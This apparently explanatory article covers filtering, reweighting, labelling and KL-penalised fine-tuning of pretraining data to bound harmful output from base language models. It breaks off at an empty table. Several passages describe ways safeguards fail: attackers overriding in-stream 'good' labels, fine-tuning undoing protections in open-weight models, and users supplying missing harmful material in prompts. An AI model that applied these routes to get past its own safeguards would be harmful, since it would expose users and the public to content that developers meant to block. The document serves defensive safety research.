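# Filtering pretraining data with harm classifiers to limit harmful output from base language models

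## Base models, harm classifiers and the rate to be bounded

A base model is a language model that has been pretrained but not yet trained to follow instructions or suit people's preferences. In pretraining, a developer fits a neural network to a very large collection of text (the corpus). Given the start of a text, the base model produces a continuation that is likely given the patterns in its corpus. Most of the corpus usually comes from the web, which contains hate speech, incitement and instructions for crimes, and a base model produces some of that as well. To reduce such output, developers can filter the pretraining data. The developer runs a harm classifier (a second, usually much smaller model) over the documents, removes those with high scores or gives them less weight, and trains the base model on the result.

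If a filter reduces harmful documents from 1% of the corpus to a known smaller share, the developer would like to promise an upper limit on how often the trained model produces harmful text. No single published theorem seems to give such a limit based on the share of harmful documents left in the corpus. The argument has to combine elementary inequalities with results proved for other purposes, and it depends a good deal on which rate the developer wants to limit.

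### Why a base model copies the proportions of its corpus

A language model processes text one token at a time (a token is a word or a piece of one). At each step of training, it assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave the actual next token. Over a document x, these losses add up to −ln q(x), where q(x) is the probability the model gives the whole document. Pretraining reduces the average of −ln q(x) over the corpus, which is the cross-entropy loss.

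Suppose that 1 in 100 of the corpus texts with a certain opening continue with an insult, and that the model gives this continuation a probability r. Its average loss in predicting whether the insult follows is −0.01 ln r − 0.99 ln(1 − r). This loss is lowest at r = 1%, where it is 0.056, and rises to 0.070 at r = 0.1% and 0.127 at r = 10%. A model that almost never produces the insult therefore has a higher loss than one that produces it as often as the corpus does.

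*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) treats pretraining as density estimation, the statistical task of approximating a probability distribution from samples. The paper shows that if the model's probability for every text in some set is multiplied by a factor s, and all probabilities are then rescaled to sum to 1, the slope of the loss at s = 1 is the model's total probability for the set minus the corpus's. The paper is about false statements and applies this to the set of texts to which the model assigns a probability above a threshold, but the algebra is the same for any set, including harmful texts. If 1% of the corpus and 3% of the model's output are harmful, the slope is 0.02, so reducing s slightly would lower the loss. A model at a minimum of the loss therefore matches the corpus's share of harmful text, provided that its parameters allow it to raise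 or lower the probability of all harmful texts by the same factor. That assumption is plausible for a large network.

### What counts as harmful

The harmful set, H, contains the texts that a stated policy counts as harmful. *Safety Pretraining* (Maini, Goyal and colleagues, 2025) scores documents from 0 to 5, with mild profanity at 1 and hate speech or violent threats at 5. A document that scores 2 is in H if the policy's threshold is 1, but not if it is 3.

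The base rate is the share of the unfiltered corpus that lies in H, so 100 harmful documents in 10,000 make a base rate of 1%. In *Towards Safer Pretraining*, Mendu, Yenala and colleagues (2025) sorted a million pages from each of three web collections into safe, topical (such as a news report on a riot or a page on suicide prevention) and toxic. Toxic pages made up 4.1% of Common Crawl, the raw web archive behind most corpora. They made up 2.1% of C4 and 3.9% of FineWeb, which are cleaned-up derivatives of Common Crawl. If topical pages also counted as harmful, FineWeb's base rate would be up to 14.5%.

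Developers' policies differ at least as widely. Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025), in *What Are They Filtering Out?*, reviewed 55 technical reports, found eight kinds of filtering strategy, and ran seven filters on the same web text. A widely used list of banned words removed 4.2% of the sentences that named Western women and 2.3% of those that named Western men, while a commercial toxicity classifier removed about 0.1% of each. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes filters for sexual content and personal data, and leaves tailored detection of individual harms to future work. Qwen3Guard, one of the moderation models covered in *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (2026), has a third label, "controversial", for cases that depend on context or policy. Any bound on harmful output is relative to a particular H, so a developer can easily get a small bound by choosing a narrow H.

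### What a classifier does with a document

A classifier gives a document a harm score between 0 and 1, intended as the probability that the document is harmful. Maini and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini grade a sample of web pages on their six-level scale, then trained a small text-embedding model to reproduce the grades. Their final score was the higher of that model's grade and the grade from a larger language model prompted with the same scale. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) wanted to remove biology relevant to weapons. They began with a word search because it takes almost no compute, and it cleared about 92% of documents. In the two-stage version of their filter, only the remaining documents went to a trained classifier, whose probability they compared with a threshold.

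A threshold on the classifier's scores determines which documents it flags, and it can miss harmful documents or flag harmless ones. Recall is the share of harmful documents that it flags, and the false-positive rate is the share of harmless documents that it flags. In one odd false positive, a model that Maini and colleagues tried gave 4 out of 5 to a cheerful article about motorised sunglasses, citing "self-harm and potential radiation exposure".

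A classifier is calibrated if its scores match observed frequencies, so that one in ten of the texts it scores 0.1 is harmful. Calibration differs from accuracy. If 1% of the documents in a corpus are harmful, a classifier that scores every document 0.01 is perfectly calibrated but useless as a filter. *RealToxicityPrompts* (Gehman, Gururangan et al., 2020) treats scores from Perspective API, a widely used toxicity classifier, as probabilities because Perspective's developers had calibrated it. However, they had trained it on comments from Wikipedia and news sites, and it may not be as well calibrated on whole web pages.

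### The running example

Take a corpus in which 1% of documents are harmful, and a classifier that flags 95% of the harmful documents and 5% of the harmless ones. For 10,000 documents the counts are these:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Harmless | 495 | 9,405 | 9,900 |
| Total | 590 | 9,410 | 10,000 |

Only 16% of the flagged documents are harmful, because harmless documents far outnumber harmful ones in the unfiltered data. If the developer deletes everything flagged, 5 of the remaining 9,410 documents are harmful, a residual harm rate of about 0.053%.

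These numbers are somewhat optimistic. The base rate is lower than Mendu and colleagues measured on the web. The combined classifier of Maini and colleagues reached 95% recall when H included everything from mild profanity upwards, but 75% with the threshold at 3. Both recall figures measure agreement with GPT-4o-mini's grades rather than with human judgment. On the same test, a simple profanity checker of the kind used for earlier corpora caught 3% and 9% at those two thresholds.

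The KL divergence from p to q measures how far the distribution q is from p. It is the average of ln(p(x)/q(x)) over texts x drawn from p, measured in nats. Its value depends on the order of the two distributions. If documents are classed only as harmful or not harmful, the divergence from the original corpus (1% harmful) to the cleaned one (0.053% harmful) is 0.020 nats, and the divergence in the other direction is 0.008 nats. Cross-entropy loss equals the KL divergence from corpus to model plus a constant that depends only on the corpus, so pretraining reduces the divergence in that direction.

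### Three rates that people run together

The harmful share of the corpus is measured by counting documents. The unprompted harmful output rate is the probability that a text sampled from the model without a prompt lies in H. The prompted rate is the probability that the continuation of a given prompt is harmful, or the average of that probability over a stated set of prompts. Kalai and colleagues define their error rate in the same two ways, first as q(E) for a set E of erroneous texts and then as an average over a prompt distribution. Their definitions apply here with H in place of E.

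The cross-entropy argument ties the first rate to the second, the unprompted rate. It constrains the third much less, because the unprompted rate is an average over all the openings the model would produce, weighted by how often it produces each one. An unprompted rate of 0.05% could come entirely from an opening that occurs once in 2,000 texts and leads to harm every time.

Gehman and colleagues measured all three for GPT-2, an early OpenAI model. They found that 4.3% of the documents in its corpus were toxic. They also drew short samples from the model in sets of 25 and measured how often a set contained at least one toxic sample: 33% of the time without a prompt, 48% after non-toxic prompts and 88% after toxic ones. These percentages are higher than the per-sample rates because one toxic sample is enough for a whole set to count. If the samples are independent, 33% corresponds to about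 1.6% per sample, and the other two to averages of at least 2.6% and 8.1%. The per-sample rates are still only loosely comparable with the corpus figure, because the samples were at most 20 tokens long and the corpus figure is for whole documents.

The toxicity of later base models' output also depends on the prompt. *OPT* (2022) reports that all three models it compared were more likely to produce toxic continuations as the prompts became more toxic. Mendu and colleagues cut web snippets at the point most likely to bring out toxic text and gave the openings to six base models. They labelled each opening and its continuation as one text, which was toxic for 9.6% of the safe openings and 76% of the toxic ones. The toxic openings themselves probably account for part of the 76%.

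### Propensity and capability

All of these rates measure propensity, which is how often a model produces harmful text. They don't measure capability, which is whether the model can produce such text competently when someone tries to elicit it. A model might write a working recipe for a poison only once in ten million unprompted samples, yet reliably supply it to a user who asks in the right way. Another model might insult people in one of every ten texts but be unable to produce a working recipe.

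Much of the recent research on filtering concerns capability. O'Brien and colleagues tested their models with multiple-choice biology questions that could serve as a proxy for weapons knowledge. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, did the same at Anthropic for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A model that fails such a test cannot give much expert help from memory, but its score is little evidence of how often it would produce hateful or violent text unprompted. Filtering can also affect capability and propensity together. OPT's developers suspected that unmoderated social media posts in the corpus had made the model both more prone to produce toxic text and better at detecting it, so a filter that makes a model less toxic may also reduce its ability to detect toxicity. A bound on the harmful output rate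 is a bound on propensity, and is not evidence that the model lacks harmful knowledge.

### Why people want the bound in pretraining

Developers can also act later, by fine-tuning the finished model to refuse or avoid harmful requests, and many do both, as Beam's did. The case for acting early is that later fixes are shallow. Chen and colleagues point to research in which attempts to remove knowledge after pretraining either left it recoverable or damaged other abilities. Maini and colleagues write that "alignment is not unlearning", and found that a conventionally pretrained model with safety training resumed giving many harmful answers after ordinary fine-tuning on school mathematics problems. The problem is worse with open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and change. O'Brien and colleagues report that several hundred steps of fine-tuning or fewer were enough to undo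 existing safeguards.

There is a mathematical attraction as well. During pretraining the target is a corpus, and one can count the documents in it.

### The chain from corpus to use

Any bound on the rate of harmful output has to account in turn for the corpus, the filtered corpus, the trained model and the model in use, and it can become weaker at each stage.

The base rate of the corpus is an estimate, because Mendu and colleagues labelled their three million pages with a prompted language model that missed about a fifth of the toxic pages in a hand-labelled test. The test set also had a much higher proportion of toxic pages than the web does, so false alarms make up a larger share of the flagged pages in the corpus than they did in the test.

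The cleaned corpus still contains the harmful documents that the classifier missed, and their number is unknown. Chen and colleagues had no labelled documents, so they tested their classifiers on synthetic ones. When they added the classifier that did best on this test as a second stage to the filter they eventually used, the resulting model had slightly more weapons knowledge than one trained on unfiltered data. They suspect that real pretraining documents differ too much from the synthetic ones. A recall of 95% measured on test documents may therefore not hold for the pretraining corpus.

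The trained model matches the cleaned corpus only approximately. Kalai and colleagues prove that models trained on error-free text will still produce errors where valid and invalid statements are hard to tell apart, and there is no obvious reason why this would not also apply to harmful output. *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* (2025) notes that models also accumulate error as they generate. *Entropy-Aligned Decoding of LMs for Better Writing and Reasoning* (2026) shows that, in the worst case, a model with a small cross-entropy error can drift far from the true distribution over a long text.

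Users choose the prompts, and few sample from q unmodified. Gehman and colleagues dropped the least likely tokens at each step, and Mendu and colleagues always took the most likely token. Users can also put the missing material in the prompt, and O'Brien and colleagues found that their filtered models could still use dangerous information supplied this way. Fine-tuning changes q itself, so a limit derived for the old q no longer applies.

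## Removing or down-weighting documents when the harm score is right

To compare the main ways to clean a corpus, suppose that the classifier gives every document in H a harm score of exactly 1 and every other document a score of 0, and that the trained model reproduces the proportions of its training text exactly. The unprompted harmful output rate then equals the residual harm rate, so we only need to work out what each method does to the corpus. Real classifiers and models meet neither assumption exactly, so the rates below are best cases.

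### Removal

Let p(x) be the share of document x in the original corpus and η the base rate. After the developer deletes H, the shares of the remaining documents add up to 1 − η, and dividing by that total makes them add up to 1 again:

p_clean(x) = p(x) / (1 − η) if x is outside H, and 0 if x is in H

The cleaned distribution, p_clean, is the original distribution conditioned on "not harmful", so its residual harm rate is zero for any base rate. In the running example, the share of each harmless document rises by a factor of 1/0.99, so harmless documents keep their proportions to one another. The KL divergence from the cleaned corpus to the original is −ln(1 − η), about 0.010 nats. In the opposite direction it is infinite, because p_clean gives zero probability to the harmful texts in the original corpus. A neural language model gives every token some probability, so it could approach p_clean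 but not match it.

### Exponential reweighting

The developer can instead keep every document and multiply its share by e^(−λs(x)), where s(x) is the harm score and λ sets the strength. Harmless documents keep a weight of 1, and harmful ones get e^(−λ). The new shares add up to Z = ηe^(−λ) + 1 − η. Dividing by Z gives the reweighted distribution p_λ(x) = p(x)e^(−λs(x)) / Z, and the harmful part of it is the residual harm rate:

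r = ηe^(−λ) / (ηe^(−λ) + 1 − η)

At λ = 2, the weight of a harmful document is 0.135. The 100 harmful documents in 10,000 then count as 13.5 alongside 9,900 harmless ones, so the residual rate is about 0.14%. The table gives other values for the running example and for the 3.9% of toxic pages that Mendu and colleagues found in FineWeb.

| λ | Weight of a harmful document | Residual rate from 1% | Residual rate from 3.9% |
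|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1% | 3.9% |
| 1 | 0.37 | 0.37% | 1.5% |
| 2 | 0.135 | 0.14% | 0.55% |
| 3 | 0.050 | 0.050% | 0.20% |
| 5 | 0.0067 | 0.0068% | 0.027% |
| Removal | 0 | 0 | 0 |

As λ grows, e^(−λ) goes to zero and p_λ approaches p_clean, so removal is the limiting case of reweighting. Reweighting divides the odds of a harmful document, η/(1 − η), by e^λ, so reducing the harmful share from 1% to 0.01% requires λ ≈ 4.6. The imperfect filter in the running example, which left a harmful share of 0.053%, did as well as reweighting with a perfect harm score and λ ≈ 2.9.

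The same formula applies to a prompt if η is the harmful share of the documents that begin with it. If half of those documents are harmful, λ = 2 lowers the share to 12%, and if nine in ten are, to 55%. If all are harmful, the share stays at 100%, because down-weighting shrinks every continuation by the same factor, which cancels. Removal lowers the share to zero in the first two cases. In the third, it deletes every document that begins with the prompt, so the corpus no longer determines what the model writes after it.

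### Putting the weights into practice

One way to apply the weights is to multiply each document's loss by e^(−λs(x)). Averaged over the original corpus, the weighted loss equals Z times the ordinary cross-entropy loss over p_λ, so its minimum is at p_λ. (Fine-tuning a finished model with a KL penalty can lead to the same distribution.) In *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023) tested a version called reward-weighted regression, which multiplies the log-probability of each sentence by exp(R/β). Here R is the negative of the sentence's probability of being toxic, so 1/β corresponds to λ. This method did rather poorly in their comparison.

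The developer can instead sample, keeping each harmful document with probability e^(−λ) and training on the kept documents at full weight. At λ = 2, this keeps about 13.5 of the 100 harmful documents on average, though in a corpus this small the number could easily be 10 or 17. With millions of harmful documents, the chance variation is negligible.

Loss weighting and sampling give the same average gradient, up to a constant factor close to 1, but sampling makes the gradient noisier. (The gradient is the direction in which a training step changes the model's parameters, and each step estimates it from a small random batch.) With loss weighting, a harmful document contributes 13.5% of its usual gradient every time it comes up, while with sampling it contributes its full gradient 13.5% of the time, which has the same mean but a mean square 7.4 times as large. However, loss weighting uses as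 much compute on a heavily down-weighted document as on any other.

If 1% of documents are harmful, removing or down-weighting them loses little information. Survey statisticians measure the information in a weighted sample by its effective sample size, which is the square of the sum of the weights divided by the sum of their squares. For 10,000 documents, with 100 at a weight of 0.135 and the rest at 1, it is about 9,925, compared with 9,900 if the 100 are removed. The loss becomes serious only if a large part of the corpus gets a low weight. If half the documents had a weight of 0.135, the effective sample size would be about 6,300.

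A developer can also weight documents unequally by repeating some more than others. Training seven times on the harmless documents and once on the harmful ones gives the harmful ones a relative weight of 1/7, which corresponds to λ ≈ 1.95. But all seven passes (epochs) cover the same 9,900 harmless documents, so the later passes add less and less. Removal also involves some repetition if the developer fixes the number of training tokens in advance. Korbak and colleagues discarded the low-scoring documents and trained for several epochs on the rest, and O'Brien and colleagues trained their filtered models for slightly more than one epoch to match the unfiltered model's 550 billion tokens. For perfect removal at a base rate of 1%, 1.01 epochs would be enough.

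### Documents or tokens

A long page may contain only one harmful sentence. Korbak and colleagues' filtering method scores a document by averaging the scores of its sentences, so a page with 99 harmless sentences that score 0 and one harmful sentence that scores 1 averages 0.01 and will probably pass. Models can still learn from short passages. Rathi and Radford (2026) note in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* that GPT-2 picked up basic French from English documents that happened to quote a few French phrases.

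They therefore classified individual tokens. They tried to keep medical knowledge out of their models while preserving knowledge of biology. Medical knowledge stood in for dangerous knowledge, which models of that size would not acquire anyway. One method, loss masking, leaves a flagged token in the text but sets its loss to zero, so it still serves as context for later tokens. The other method sets the loss to zero and also replaces the token with a placeholder. If the labels were perfect and the model fit the data exactly, loss masking would teach the model the corpus's next-token distribution conditioned on the next token being harmless, which amounts to removal one token at a time.

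Rathi and Radford trained models with 521 million parameters on text after filtering out between 3% and 50% of the tokens. For the same damage to the prediction of medical text, filtering tokens damaged the prediction of biology text less than filtering documents did. This advantage should be largest when harmful content appears in short passages. If a whole page is a manual for some crime, the two methods would delete much the same text. Some developers already filter personal data within documents. Beam's filters, for example, could redact personal data as well as remove it.

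### Should harmful text stay in the corpus?

One argument for soft weights is that harm comes in degrees. If the developer divides the 0–5 scale of Maini and colleagues by 5 to get a score between 0 and 1, then at λ = 2 a document graded 2 gets a weight of 0.45 and one graded 3 gets 0.30. A filter with its threshold at 3 would keep the first in full and delete the second. Graders will often disagree about whether a document is a 2 or a 3, and their choice changes its weight less with soft weights than with the filter. However, the formula for r above no longer applies, because it assumes every score is either 0 or 1.

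Removing a harmful document also removes any useful facts in it. Maini and colleagues kept such facts by having a language model rewrite documents. For example, it turned a page describing a postcard of the 1920 lynchings in Duluth, Minnesota, into a conversation in which a parent explains to a child what the picture shows and why the lynchings happened. They produced over 100 billion tokens of rewritten text, which takes much more compute than keeping the facts by lowering the documents' weight.

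The argument with the most experimental support is that a model needs some harmful text to recognise harm. In *Teaching Models to Understand (but not Generate) High-risk Data*, Wang, Finlayson and colleagues (2025) continued pretraining a model whose developers had filtered its corpus for toxicity. They used 4 billion tokens, about 5% of them from toxic Reddit documents. They then trained simple classifiers to distinguish toxic from harmless comments using the model's internal activations. The original model, with no toxic Reddit text, produced the least toxic output but was the worst at this task. Adding only the harmless sentences from the same documents did not help. Other models saw the toxic sentences as context but were not trained to predict them (the loss on those sentences was set to zero). These models recognised toxicity better than a model trained on the sentences in the ordinary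 way, and produced far less toxic text.

The ability to recognize harmful text may matter once a developer trains the model to refuse. When Maini and colleagues trained only on documents graded 0, the finished chat model complied with 43.8% of harmful requests, compared with 38.8% for one trained on the raw data. They measured this after safety training and further fine-tuning on mathematics, so it is not evidence that removal makes a base model produce harmful output unprompted more often. *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (Sam, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) tested base models by having them complete the beginnings of harmful texts. The model trained throughout on safe data was the least safe of the four compared. But the other three had all trained on rewritten harmful text and examples of refusals at some stage, and none had trained on raw web text. The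 experiment therefore shows that those additions help, but it did not test whether removal is worse than doing nothing. None of these experiments tried exponential weights, and it is unclear how much of the ability to recognize harmful text would remain at a weight of 0.135.

The case for removal is strongest for specific knowledge. If 1,000 documents contain the same dangerous recipe, down-weighting them at λ = 2 still leaves the equivalent of 135 documents, which may be plenty for a model to learn it. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that exposure to bad text helps only with propensities such as toxicity, because a model can be abusive without any precise information, whereas scientific facts come from a small part of the corpus. This is speculation, but it would explain why filtering worked well for them and less well for researchers who filtered for toxicity.

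Removing knowledge also doesn't necessarily make it harder to train a model to refuse. Rathi and Radford found that their token-filtered models learned to refuse medical questions better than an unfiltered model. Removal is also simpler, because deleted documents take no compute to train on and other people can check that they are gone. It looks like the better choice for a policy aimed at weapons or poisons. There is a good case for keeping some insults and hate speech, in some form, because the harmful text is less informative and recognising it is more useful.

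### Keeping the text but marking it

In conditional training, the developer keeps all the text and labels it. Korbak and colleagues put a "good" token before each sentence that scored above a threshold and a "bad" token before the rest. They trained on the labeled text with the ordinary loss, then sampled from the finished model after a "good" token. Conditional training was the best method overall in their comparison. *Steerable by Design* (Castillo, Liu and colleagues, 2026) traces the idea to before modern language models. CTRL, a 2019 model, used codes for a document's source, such as its web address or section of Reddit. Korbak's group found that labeling each segment worked substantially better than using a single label per document.

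In the ideal case, each document starts with a correct "good" or "bad" token, and the model fits the labelled corpus exactly. The original corpus is a mixture of 99% p_clean and 1% harmful text, so the model learns both parts. After a "good" token, it samples from p_clean, just as if the developer had deleted H. If the developer leaves the token out, the model generates one itself, which is "bad" 1% of the time, so the harmful output rate returns to 1%.

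A user can raise this probability through the prompt. Castillo and colleagues point out that a model without a label has to infer the kind of text from context, so a few sentences can switch it to a different kind. If an opening is 50 times as common in harmful documents as in harmless ones, it raises the probability that the text is harmful from a base rate of 1% to 34%, by Bayes' rule. A "good" label that the model always follows would prevent this. But in Korbak's method the label is a token in the same stream as the text, so an attacker may be able to insert a different label or outweigh it with contrary text.

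Castillo and colleagues therefore built a model with a separate channel for labels. An encoder network processes the labels, and the network that generates text can use the encoder's output but cannot change it. Instead of "good" and "bad", the researchers used 844 labels for features of the coming text, which they derived from the internal features of another language model. They report that this control held up under adversarial prompts that defeated prompt-based steering in comparable models. Wang and colleagues' more basic objection to control tokens is that the model still learns to generate the harmful text, so anyone with the weights can look for a way to bring it out.

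Maini and colleagues instead put their labels inside the text, as a special token called the harmfulness tag. They inserted it at random positions in each unsafe passage, amounting to 5% of the passage's length, and never in safe text. The model learns to predict the tag like any other token. If it fits this data exactly, the probability it gives to a tag coming next is roughly 0.05 times the probability that the passage is unsafe, given the text so far, so its tag predictions work as a running harm classifier.

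Tagging alone does not lower the harmful output rate, since an exact model would reproduce the harmful 1% with the tags in it. Maini and colleagues get the reduction when generating text, using a variant of beam search, which keeps several candidate texts and extends each by one token at a time. At every step, their version computes for each candidate the probability that a tag comes next, discards the half with the highest probabilities, and keeps the most likely of the remaining texts. It discards half even when all the candidates are harmful or all are harmless, so there is no fixed limit on the tag's probability from which to derive a bound. The method also depends on the user running this search, which nobody can enforce once the weights are public.

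### A blocklist, a classifier and a threshold

To remove weapons-relevant biology, O'Brien and colleagues had to search 410 million web documents and a smaller, more specialised collection used for the last 50 billion tokens of training (the annealing phase).

To build a list of search terms, they had a large language model extract technical terms from 15,231 scientific papers that experts had labelled as relevant, and then check that each term by itself pointed to biological risk. They dropped terms that were much more common in ordinary biology papers, which left 6,178. The word search escalated every document that contained at least two of these terms, which was 8.42% of the web documents (about 35 million) and 9.36% of the annealing documents.

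The search caught 98% of the relevant documents in a test set, but more than half of what it flagged there was harmless. High recall matters most at this stage because the classifier checks only the documents that the search flags. High recall is probably easier to achieve for virology, which has a distinctive vocabulary, than for threats or hate speech, which often consist of ordinary words.

Escalated documents went to ModernBERT-Large, a small language model fine-tuned on about 198,000 labelled examples. Most of the original examples were scientific papers, so the researchers added versions rewritten as lectures, exams and articles, and some web pages labelled by a larger model. The classifier scored long documents in pieces and flagged the whole document if any piece exceeded the threshold. A threshold of 0.5 removed 2.02% of the annealing documents and 0.94% of the web documents. The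 researchers preferred a threshold of 0.0105, which removed 4.96% of the annealing documents, a little over half of those escalated. They replaced the removed documents with others that the search had escalated but the classifier had cleared, so that the share of scientific text stayed about the same.

For two of their main models, O'Brien and colleagues skipped the classifier for the web documents and deleted everything the search had flagged. This lowered general benchmark scores so little that they came to think filtering too little is a more common problem than filtering too much.

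Running both stages on both collections took about a day and a half on 80 Nvidia H100 chips. Filtering and the preparation for it added 0.83% to the compute for training one model with 6.9 billion parameters. About 70% of the added compute went into generating and labelling examples and training the classifier, which the developer would not have to repeat for the next model.

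## Fine-tuning with a KL penalty towards the same target

A developer who already has a base model trained on unfiltered text may not need to pretrain again to reach the reweighted distribution. They can fine-tune the model to lower its average harm score, with a KL penalty for diverging from the original model. With perfect optimisation, this gives the same distribution as exponentially reweighting the corpus. Real training is imperfect, and fine-tuning and pretraining tend to leave different errors.

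Fine-tuning of this kind usually uses reinforcement learning. The model generates texts, a scoring function gives each one a reward, and training makes high-reward texts more likely. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) is an early example. People chose the best of four continuations, a reward model learned from their choices, and the language model was then trained to write text that the reward model scored highly. This method became known as reinforcement learning from human feedback. To reduce harmful output, the developer can use the negative of the harm score as the reward.

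### Deriving the optimum

Let q₀(x) be the base model's probability for a text x, and q(x) the fine-tuned model's. Fine-tuning minimises

F(q) = E_q[s(x)] + β KL(q, q₀)

where E_q is an average over texts drawn from q and β is the price of each nat. The divergence is also an average over texts drawn from q, so the two terms combine into

F(q) = β E_q[ln(q(x) / (q₀(x)e^(−s(x)/β)))]

The values q₀(x)e^(−s(x)/β) add up to some Z below 1, so we divide by Z to get a probability distribution:

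q*(x) = q₀(x)e^(−s(x)/β) / Z

Substituting it back gives F(q) = β KL(q, q*) − β ln Z. The last term does not depend on q. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only if the two distributions are equal, so the optimum is q*. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) gives this result for a general reward.

This is the formula for exponential reweighting, with q₀ in place of the corpus and 1/β in place of λ. If the base model matches the corpus, q* equals p_λ with λ = 1/β. In the running example, β = 0.5 corresponds to λ = 2 and lowers the harmful output rate from 1% to 0.14%. The optimal model is only 0.006 nats from the base model. If the base model does not match the corpus, its errors carry over to q*. A base model that produces harmful text 1.5% of the time would still do so 0.21% of the time after the same fine-tuning.

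Korbak, Perez and Buckley interpret the formula as Bayes' rule. The base model is the prior, e^(−s/β) acts as the probability that a text passes a test, and q* is the distribution of texts that pass. At β = 0.5, harmless texts always pass and harmful ones pass 13.5% of the time. A developer could sample from q* without any training by drawing texts from the base model and discarding those that fail. This method, called rejection sampling, would keep 99.1% of the draws in the running example. But it needs the classifier at run time, and anyone with the weights can leave the classifier out.

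Without the penalty, every model that produces only harmless text scores equally well, including one that always writes the same harmless sentence. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (Dymetman, 2026) shows how the penalty breaks this tie when scores are 0 or 1. As β goes to zero, q* approaches the base model conditioned on "not harmful", which is the fully harmless distribution closest to the base model in KL(q, q₀). If the base model matches the corpus, this distribution is p_clean, so removal is the limiting case of fine-tuning as well.

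### Why equal targets can give different models

Pretraining on the reweighted corpus minimises KL(target, model), averaged over texts in the corpus, while fine-tuning minimises KL(model, target), averaged over texts the model writes. Both are zero when the model matches the target, so the choice between them only matters if the network cannot represent the target or training stops early.

*TMPO* (2026) formally contrasts the two directions of KL divergence. If the model gives zero probability to a text in the target, KL(target, model) is infinite, while that text adds nothing to KL(model, target). The fine-tuning direction, KL(model, target), still penalizes omitting text, because the model has to move the lost probability to other texts. In the table, Welsh stands for any rare, harmless kind of text that makes up 1% of the target.

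| Error in the model | KL(target, model), as in pretraining | KL(model, target), as in fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Never produces Welsh | infinite | 0.010 |
| Produces Welsh at a tenth of the right rate | 0.014 | 0.007 |
| Harmful 1% of the time when the target is 0.01% | 0.009 | 0.036 |
| Harmful 1% of the time when the target is zero | 0.010 | infinite |

Pretraining penalizes a model heavily for failing to cover text in the target, but only lightly for harmful text it can still produce. *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) argues that the heavy penalty keeps the model's range broad enough to produce valid new text. Fine-tuning reverses these penalties, so in principle it is better suited to limiting harm.

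The last row also means that fine-tuning cannot use p_clean directly as its target. A standard language model gives every text some probability, so, as Dymetman points out, KL(model, target) is infinite for any target that excludes some texts. All such models are then equally bad by this measure, so β has to stay above zero. Pretraining on the cleaned corpus avoids this problem because KL(p_clean, model) is finite.

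A very small β can favour a model that produces little variety. Dymetman gives an example with five possible outputs, three of them valid, and only two candidate models. The first produces valid outputs 93% of the time and keeps them in nearly their original proportions. The second produces valid outputs 98% of the time, but 88% of its outputs are identical. The objective prefers the second model once β falls below about 0.064. Dymetman argues that the same pressure causes real models to collapse onto a few outputs when they cannot represent the target exactly. He cites evidence from models trained on problems with checkable answers. Their accuracy on a single attempt rose, but the share of problems they solved at least once in many attempts fell, sometimes below the base model's. According to *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a KL penalty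 merely opposes this pressure and needs careful tuning.

The pressure should be much weaker when the aim is to remove 1% of the output. The base model has F(q₀) = 0.01, since its average harm score is 0.01 and its KL penalty is zero. A fine-tuned model that does at least as well must have β KL(q, q₀) ≤ 0.01, so at β = 0.5 it stays within 0.02 nats of the base model. Collapse onto a few texts would raise the KL divergence by many nats, and the added penalty would exceed any possible reduction in the harm score. On hard mathematics problems, by contrast, most of a base model's answers may be wrong, so fine-tuning can increase the reward far more.

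The tendency to narrow is also not a strict rule. *Divergence controls entropy in distillation* (2026) studies student models that learn to imitate a teacher. Its analysis suggests that minimising KL(model, target) can make the student's output more varied than the teacher's if the gap between the two models is too large. But in its experiments with large language models, the average variety did not rise in this way.

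### Samples, rare text and cost

In pretraining, the corpus supplies the correct next token at every position. In reinforcement learning, the model typically gets one score for a whole text, so training needs many samples to determine which choices mattered. This makes the gradient noisier and limits what the model can learn about rare text. If a model would write a certain recipe for poison once in ten million samples, a fine-tuning run of one million samples will probably never produce it. Training may still make the recipe less likely by generalising from other harmful texts, but it would not penalise the recipe directly. A filter can remove the recipe from the corpus however rarely the model would have written it. Developers can reduce this difference by fine-tuning on prompts that bring out harmful text, though they have to think of the prompts.

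Sampling from the model also has an advantage. If the base model produces some kind of insult more often than it appears in the corpus, the excess will show up in the samples, and fine-tuning can correct it. Pretraining on a reweighted corpus corrects it only indirectly, by improving the overall fit.

A developer can also fine-tune by minimising the KL divergence in the same direction as pretraining does. *Beyond Mode Collapse* (2026) calls this intractable because it requires samples from the target. This is a serious obstacle when good outputs are rare, but in the running example rejection sampling would supply the samples with almost no extra computation. Korbak, Perez and Buckley describe an existing method of this type, Generative Distributional Control, and report that it performs comparably to KL-regularised reinforcement learning.

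Fine-tuning usually takes much less compute than pretraining on filtered data if the base model already exists. When a developer changes the definition of harm, they can fine-tune again, but a new filter requires pretraining again. If the developer was going to pretrain anyway, the difference is small because filtering adds little compute. But others can often undo fine-tuned changes easily, as discussed earlier.

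### How much harm fits within a KL budget

Staying close to the base model gives very little protection against outputs that the base model already produces 1% of the time, though people sometimes treat closeness as a safety guarantee in itself.

Let η be the base model's harmful output rate and h the fine-tuned model's, and suppose KL(q, q₀) ≤ K. Sorting texts into just two classes, harmful and harmless, can't increase a KL divergence (this is the data-processing inequality), so

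h ln(h/η) + (1 − h) ln((1 − h)/(1 − η)) ≤ K

With η = 1% and K = 3 nats, this allows any h up to about 77%. A model can reach that limit by making every harmful text about 77 times as likely and reducing the probability of every harmless text by a common factor.

A simpler bound follows from expanding the left-hand side. The part h ln h + (1 − h) ln(1 − h) is never below −ln 2, and (1 − h) ln(1/(1 − η)) is never negative. Dropping the second and replacing the first with −ln 2 leaves h ln(1/η) − ln 2 ≤ K, or

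h ≤ (K + ln 2) / ln(1/η)

This elementary inequality holds however the model was trained. The table compares it with the exact limit for η = 1%.

| KL budget in nats | Exact limit on the harmful rate | Simple bound |
|---|---|---|
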